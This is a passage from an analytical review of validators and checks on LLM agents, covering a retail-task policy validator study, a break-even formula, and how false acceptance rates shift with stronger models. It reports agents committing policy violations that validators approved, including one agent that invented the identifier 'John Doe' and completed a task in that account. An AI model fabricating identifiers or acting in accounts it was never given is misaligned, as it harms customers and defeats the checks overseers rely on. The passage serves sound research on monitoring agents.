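| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The agents used at least twice as many tokens and gained at most four points in safe success. Some of those tokens went to planning, so the study does not isolate the validator's token use. A third version, whose validator lacked the policy rules, did about as well.

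The poor results in Sah and colleagues' study seem to come from violations that the validator approved, although they blame agents that could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection. They report that the validator intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but about 290 runs with a validator still ended in unsafe success. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and only one of those succeeded. If the audit counted only executed actions, as the paper's definitions imply, the validator must have approved nearly all the violations in the successful runs.

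Rejections also did less harm than the paper's low recovery rates suggest, because these agents usually failed even without one. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one run without a validator, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted the entry, and the agent completed the task in that account. Sah and colleagues proposed but did not test a program check that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. This check would take almost no compute per action and would target the main problem.

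Nobody has independently replicated the study, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of its finding as very low. The study used models of 9 and 20 billion parameters, so it is also weak evidence of what a validator adds to a strong agent.

### Do stronger models change the answer?

A stronger agent gives the validator fewer wrong results to stop and more correct ones to withhold. Leaving aside the cost of running the check, the validator is worth using if

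```
L / W  >  p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − f)
```

where *p* is the base success rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. The table applies this to the retail judge, which rejects 17% of correct work and 61% of wrong work.

| Base success rate | Smallest loss from a wrong result, relative to withholding a correct one |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 times |
| 60% | 0.4 times |
| 80% | 1.1 times |
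| 90% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 5.5 times |

This fits the experience of Anthropic's engineer, whose full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The engineer found the validator unnecessary on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone. But a strong model can still fail often on hard tasks, and even Claude Opus 5.5 improved with JevAct's checks on telecom tasks. The false rejection rate also matters, because if a program check never rejects correct work, the right-hand side is zero and the check only has to cover its running cost, however strong the agent is.

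The table holds the validator's error rates fixed, but they change with the agent. Two findings on how they change seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among short Python programs that passed the original tests, those written by stronger models were more often correct. Some weaker models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unchecked first attempts, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. But in Iyengar's comparison, described earlier, the false acceptance rate rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

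Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the papers use "false positive rate" for different measures. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of approved programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests approve, which rises as models improve. An example with 1,000 attempts per agent shows that both can happen at once. It uses Iyengar's false acceptance rates and invented success rates, and assumes that the tests approve all correct work.

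| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong attempts | 900 | 130 |
| False acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong attempts approved | 14 | 40 |
| Precision of approval | 88% | 96% |

A program that passes the tests is more likely to be correct if it came from the stronger agent, even though the tests are about 20 times as likely to accept a wrong program from that agent. Precision rises because the odds that an attempt is correct grow 60-fold, more than the false acceptance rate does. If the weaker agent had succeeded 30% of the time, those odds would have grown only 16-fold and precision would have fallen slightly, from 97% to 96%. Even in the table's example, where precision rises, the number of wrong programs that reach users nearly triples, because the tests blocked most of the weaker agent's work.

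A team that upgrades its agent must therefore remeasure the validator's error rates. If the team in the example kept using the old rate of 1.5%, it would expect two wrong approvals per 1,000 attempts but get 40. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the team would need better tests. *E-valuator* does have a threshold, but resetting it requires new labelled runs, because the old ones no longer represent the agent.

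Old data can also be misleading about the agent. Iyengar used small samples of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified to forecast how many issues the later systems would collectively solve, and every forecasting method gave far too low a number.

Re-estimating a validator's false acceptance rate takes more labeling as agents improve, because the estimate requires wrong results and better agents produce fewer of them. To collect 100 wrong results, a team would need to label about 110 attempts by the weaker agent in the example, but about 770 by the stronger one.
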